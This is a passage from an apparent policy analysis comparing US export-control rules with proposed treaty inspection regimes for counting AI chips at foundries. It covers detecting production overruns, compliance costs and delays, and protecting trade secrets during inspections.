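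| Factory inspection | No, except through order records | Yes, if inspectors can test rejects | Yes, at a known foundry | Yes |
| Article VI | Yes | Yes, under the same condition | Yes, at a known foundry | Yes |

A cloned chip would still be counted. An inspector who finds 10,000 unfamiliar dies doesn't need to know who designed the layout, although that matters to the design's owner.

The table omits recycled and tampered chips because these measures mostly apply before a chip has been used. Inspectors would use the same checks to find a hidden overrun and a rejected die that someone salvaged from scrap.

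For the most part, the American rules address false customers and would miss a hidden overrun. They also offer some protection against clones, more than is usually acknowledged. The treaty designs largely address both problems, but only the provisions that apply on the factory floor would catch an overrun. A registry alone would miss one, much as the American reports would.

No treaty body has yet inspected a foundry to count AI chips. Such an inspection would combine seals, cameras and material accounts, which nuclear inspectors have used for decades. But inspectors can check nuclear material by weight, whereas a chip foundry legitimately throws away a large and changing share of what it makes.

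Some of this could be tried without a treaty. The United States could ask foundries to report on approved designers as well, and to include the numbers of wafers started, dies passed and dies scrapped. A dishonest foundry could still lie about its yield, but it would have to give the same false figures to the government and the designer every quarter. The agency could also compare the failure rates of similar chips. This would be a weak test because yields vary so much, but it would cost little, and the agency would learn what a proper inspection needs.

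### Costs and delays

The American rules cover many chips that have nothing to do with AI. The presumption applies to most modern phone processors, because they use processes finer than 16 nanometres. CSIS pointed out that a foundry might be unable to export even a chip well below the performance limit if no acceptable party could vouch for it.

The agency replied in 2025 that most customers would hardly notice. Designers in Taiwan and the trusted countries, who provide the vast majority of the foundries' revenue, could continue without a licence. The agency added that having the foundries file the reports would keep the burden small, because only a few foundries can make such chips. The paperwork does look light, since the agency estimated that the April extension would add 385 hours for 20 more approved designers, or about 19 hours each.

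Paperwork hours don't include the harm done by delays, however, and the November rule has made delays more likely. Samsung has also suspended some shipments, according to *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the Financial Times' reporting. An industry source quoted there expected the United States to license chips for consumer phones, but warned that the delay could still seriously disrupt production. Small designers will probably find this harder than large ones, because the routes that closed in November had mostly served small and medium-sized designers without approved status. An honest start-up in Singapore now needs a foreign government's approval before it can get an advanced chip made without a licence.

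Another complaint concerns competition. In its comment on the January 2025 rule, the American chip industry's trade body, SIA (2025), argued that other governments were negotiating trade deals to help their own chip companies while the United States had negotiated none. This argument is about trade policy more than customer checks, but it explains why the industry is sensitive to any rule that makes American technology harder to buy.

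CSIS doubted whether the agency had the capacity to enforce the two January rules, which rely heavily on self-reporting by companies. The April extension lends some support to that doubt, since it was partly meant to allow more time to process applications. Still, approving a few dozen designers is a much smaller job than tracking every chip after it is sold, which is a good reason to concentrate on foundries. The same reasoning applies to treaty inspectors, who would have only a few leading plants to visit.

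A production halt under Article VI would cost a foundry far more than filling in any form. TSMC takes in over $270 million a day, a good part of it from AI chips. A treaty body that could stop production would need rules against doing so carelessly or to benefit a rival foundry. The risk of losing that much revenue would also give a foundry a strong reason to make itself easy to monitor.

### Trade secrets

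The American approach avoids most confidentiality problems because it requires very little information. A foundry can identify the process and measure the die without opening the customer's design file. But it must tell the US government what an authorized designer is buying and in what quantity, which some designers would rather keep private.

Factory inspection is much more intrusive. Inspectors who can detect a falsely reported yield also learn the true yield, and a competitor would pay well for that figure. They might also see which machines a foundry uses and in what order. Taiwan already prosecutes people for copying some of this information, so its government would be reluctant to admit inspectors from China. China would be similarly reluctant to admit American inspectors to SMIC.

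The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem through "managed access", which lets a site under inspection cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, as long as inspectors can still find out what they came to check. In a foundry, inspectors would need to know how many working dies there are. They could learn much of this without seeing the process recipe, by counting wafers at a doorway, reading the exposure counters on the lithography machines and keeping the scrap under seal.

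Rejected dies are harder to check in this way, because somebody has to run the designer's test program. The designer's staff could run it while inspectors saw only whether each die passed. But a dishonest designer could alter the program to make good dies fail, so inspectors would want a copy sealed before production started. The foundry could also give inspectors encrypted test records at the end of each day and hand over the key only if a dispute arose. It couldn't change the records afterwards, but it could still falsify the measurements before encrypting them, so inspectors would have to retest some dies.
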